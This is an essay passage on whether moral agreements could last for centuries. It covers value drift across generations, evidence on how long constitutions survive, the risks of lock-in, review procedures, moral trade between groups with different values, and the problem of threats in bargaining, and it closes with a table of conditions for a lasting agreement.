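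Renewing the agreement every 19 years would also be demanding, because it would take 26 renewals to last 500 years and 526 to last 10,000. If each renewal had a 99 per cent chance of success, the agreement would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting 500 years and about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. Jefferson would not have counted every lapse as a failure, because a generation that rejects its parents' constitution is exercising its rights. But letting laws expire does not help with decisions that later generations can't undo, such as spreading a civilisation across a thousand galaxies.

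A society's values can change even without a vote, because parents pass them on imperfectly. Suppose 98 per cent of people hold a value, and in each generation 2 per cent of their children abandon it while 2 per cent of its opponents' children adopt it. Support falls to about 91 per cent after a century, or four generations, and to about 71 per cent after five centuries. It eventually settles at 50 per cent. If schools or good arguments win over 10 per cent of the opponents' children, support levels off at about 83 per cent. These rates are invented, and real ones change with events. Wealth, migration or a new religion can alter a society's values within a lifetime.

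MacAskill suggests that values are often flexible early on and rigid later, an idea Persson and Savulescu discuss in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024). Early Christians, for instance, might have taken several views of infanticide, but the one they settled on remained very hard to change for more than a thousand years. Later generations may hold such a view firmly without knowing the reasons for it. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who never hear an opinion challenged will hold it as a "dead dogma". Even if people first reached an agreement through good arguments, it could in this way become impossible to change by argument.

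### Protecting a good consensus also protects a mistaken one

Constitutions seem to last longer when people can change them. In the 2007 study by Elkins and colleagues, constitutions that were relatively easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for those that were relatively hard to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer where courts could reinterpret them. Approval by the public or an elected convention helped in democracies but not in dictatorships. According to The Local, Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's constitution has lasted two centuries mainly because Norwegians can amend it easily. Bolivians adopted a constitution in 1828 that forbade amendment for ten years, and they had replaced it by 1831.

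These are correlations, and stable countries may be more willing to allow easy amendment. But easy amendment plausibly helps constitutions last, because it gives a leader who wants something the constitution forbids an alternative to obeying or overthrowing it. Getúlio Vargas could not stand for re-election under Brazil's 1934 constitution, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. In the 1990s Brazil's president also wanted a second term, but he persuaded the legislature to amend the constitution, which survived because politicians removed the limit that stood in his way. A flexible agreement may therefore last for centuries while losing its most important promises one at a time.

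The opposite danger is an agreement so well protected that nobody can correct it. A rule that makes a moral consensus harder to overturn does so even if the consensus is wrong. Persson and Savulescu discuss a related problem that MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox: people may need to make some institutions and ideas permanent, such as tolerance of dissent, to prevent one set of values from taking over permanently. They object that a tolerant society gives intolerant movements room to grow, and one of them may eventually win and impose a much more complete lock-in.

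Some philosophers think people would need moral enhancement, possibly by biomedical means, to overcome their tendency to favour themselves and those close to them. If it worked, it might lead people to keep agreements that benefit strangers and distant generations. But whoever designed the treatment would have to decide in advance which attitudes count as improvements, and the people who received it would find it hard to notice a mistake.

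A review helps only if it is more likely to overturn wrong conclusions than right ones. Suppose a society has an 80 per cent chance of starting with the right answer to some moral question. If it locks that answer in, its chance of being right stays at 80 per cent. Suppose instead that it reviews the question every century, and each review has a 30 per cent chance of replacing a wrong answer with the right one and a 5 per cent chance of doing the reverse. In the long run, the society will be right about 86 per cent of the time (0.30/(0.30 + 0.05)). If reviews were equally likely to overturn right and wrong answers, it would be right only half the time, and lock-in would have been better.

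In the 86 per cent case, no single conclusion lasts long, but the arrangement for reviewing conclusions does. This suggests that people should make the procedure harder to change than its results, by protecting dissent, honest records and regular reviews. But nobody knows the real percentages for moral questions. And once people act irreversibly on a mistaken conclusion, later reviews can identify the mistake but can't undo it. A procedure that never allowed anyone to act, though, would produce the endless reflection that Robin Hanson fears.

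### Could trade replace agreement about values?

If people can't keep shared values for centuries, a deal between people with different values might be enough. Toby Ord introduced the term moral trade in a 2015 paper for exchanges in which at least one side acts for moral reasons. In Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob starts to recycle and Annie stops dropping litter, both think the world has improved, although neither has changed the other's mind.

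Their most important example is about dividing space. Suppose most people want an ordinary good life, with health, friendship, art and freedom, and one galaxy can provide nearly all the value they can imagine. A smaller group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians, who would lose only one galaxy out of billions. Each group would get a future it considers almost perfect.

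Trade works less well if both groups always want more. In the earlier example of serenity and ecstasy, an equal division gave each side only about half of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that some rivals could agree on a hybrid goal. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. But they also observe that rivals who seem similar may have the least to trade. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods need the same resources, while a group that cares mostly about nature might bargain with either.

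Trade between people with different moral views can promote what is right as well as keep the peace, even if only some of them hold the correct view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a case in which a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, reaches the correct moral view and bargains for what matters most. If most people care only slightly about the welfare of conscious machines, a minority that cares a great deal could offer them something in return for treating the machines well. This fails if power is so concentrated that nobody who holds the correct view has anything to offer, or if a majority bans what the minority values.

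The timing of the bargain matters here too, because people who don't yet know what they will value after reflection have a reason to accept a fair procedure, as Alice and Bob did before they knew who would be stronger. Very rich people may also be harder to bargain with. Their ordinary wants will already be satisfied, and their remaining desires, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, may have no limit.

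Threats are a dangerous counterpart to bargaining. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his galaxies. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, he loses resources he would have used for good. Either way, he will probably wish Alice had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

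A few threats, if carried out, could outweigh everything else. Suppose people devote 99 per cent of all resources to good things and 1 per cent to carrying out the worst threats they can make. If good and bad count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98 out of a possible 100. If the bad things count a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which makes the future worse than nothing.

A law against such threats would be hard to write. If Alice already keeps animals in bad conditions and Bob pays her to stop, most people would call it a trade. If she starts doing so to get him to pay her to stop, it is extortion. The payment and the result may be the same in both cases, so a judge would have to know what Alice would have done if Bob had not cared. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They say that they have not studied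 the problem closely, and that researchers publish little on it because discussing it could make threats more likely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI might make contracts that nobody could break. Trades would then not depend on trust or a lasting balance of power. Distance could also help, because the expansion of the universe would eventually carry most settled galaxies out of one another's reach, and no group could then take back what it had given up. But the worst terms of a bad bargain would be protected too. If one group used its galaxies to create suffering, nobody outside could intervene, and the victims would have had no part in the deal.

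Compromise could therefore replace agreement about the best future, but the traders would still have to agree on who owns what at the start, which threats are forbidden, who counts as a party and how to enforce the contract. The negotiators at Westphalia had to settle the same kinds of questions before Catholics and Lutherans could live under the same laws.

### Conditions for a lasting agreement

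The historical evidence covers decades, or at most a couple of centuries, and comes mostly from states that people could later reform. The table shows which conditions have some support in these cases and which are still conjecture for a period of 500 years or more.

| Condition | Reason to believe it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People can change the terms without breaking the agreement | Constitutions that are easier to amend last much longer | Supported by data, though the cause is uncertain |
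| Everyone can recognise a violation | The dates fixed at Westphalia held better than the disputed clauses of 1555 | Supported by a few cases |
| Several parties are strong enough to resist a violator | The Palatinate's ruler backed down in 1720; Weingast's theory predicts this | Supported by a few cases |
| The public has a real part in adopting the agreement | Public approval goes with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies | Modest support |
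| Each side comes to support the terms for its own moral reasons | Catholics and Protestants later defended toleration on principle | Plausible, but the truce lasted a long time without it |
| Reviews correct more mistakes than they create | Dissent and new evidence have sometimes corrected moral errors | Conjecture |
| Groups with different values can trade and then live apart | Moral trade could satisfy views that need few resources | Conjecture |
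| Nobody can profit from threats | Even rare threats could destroy most of the value of a bargain | Conjecture; no known method |
| The risk of breakdown keeps falling for thousands of years | The risk to constitutions falls between the ages of fifteen and fifty | Conjecture |
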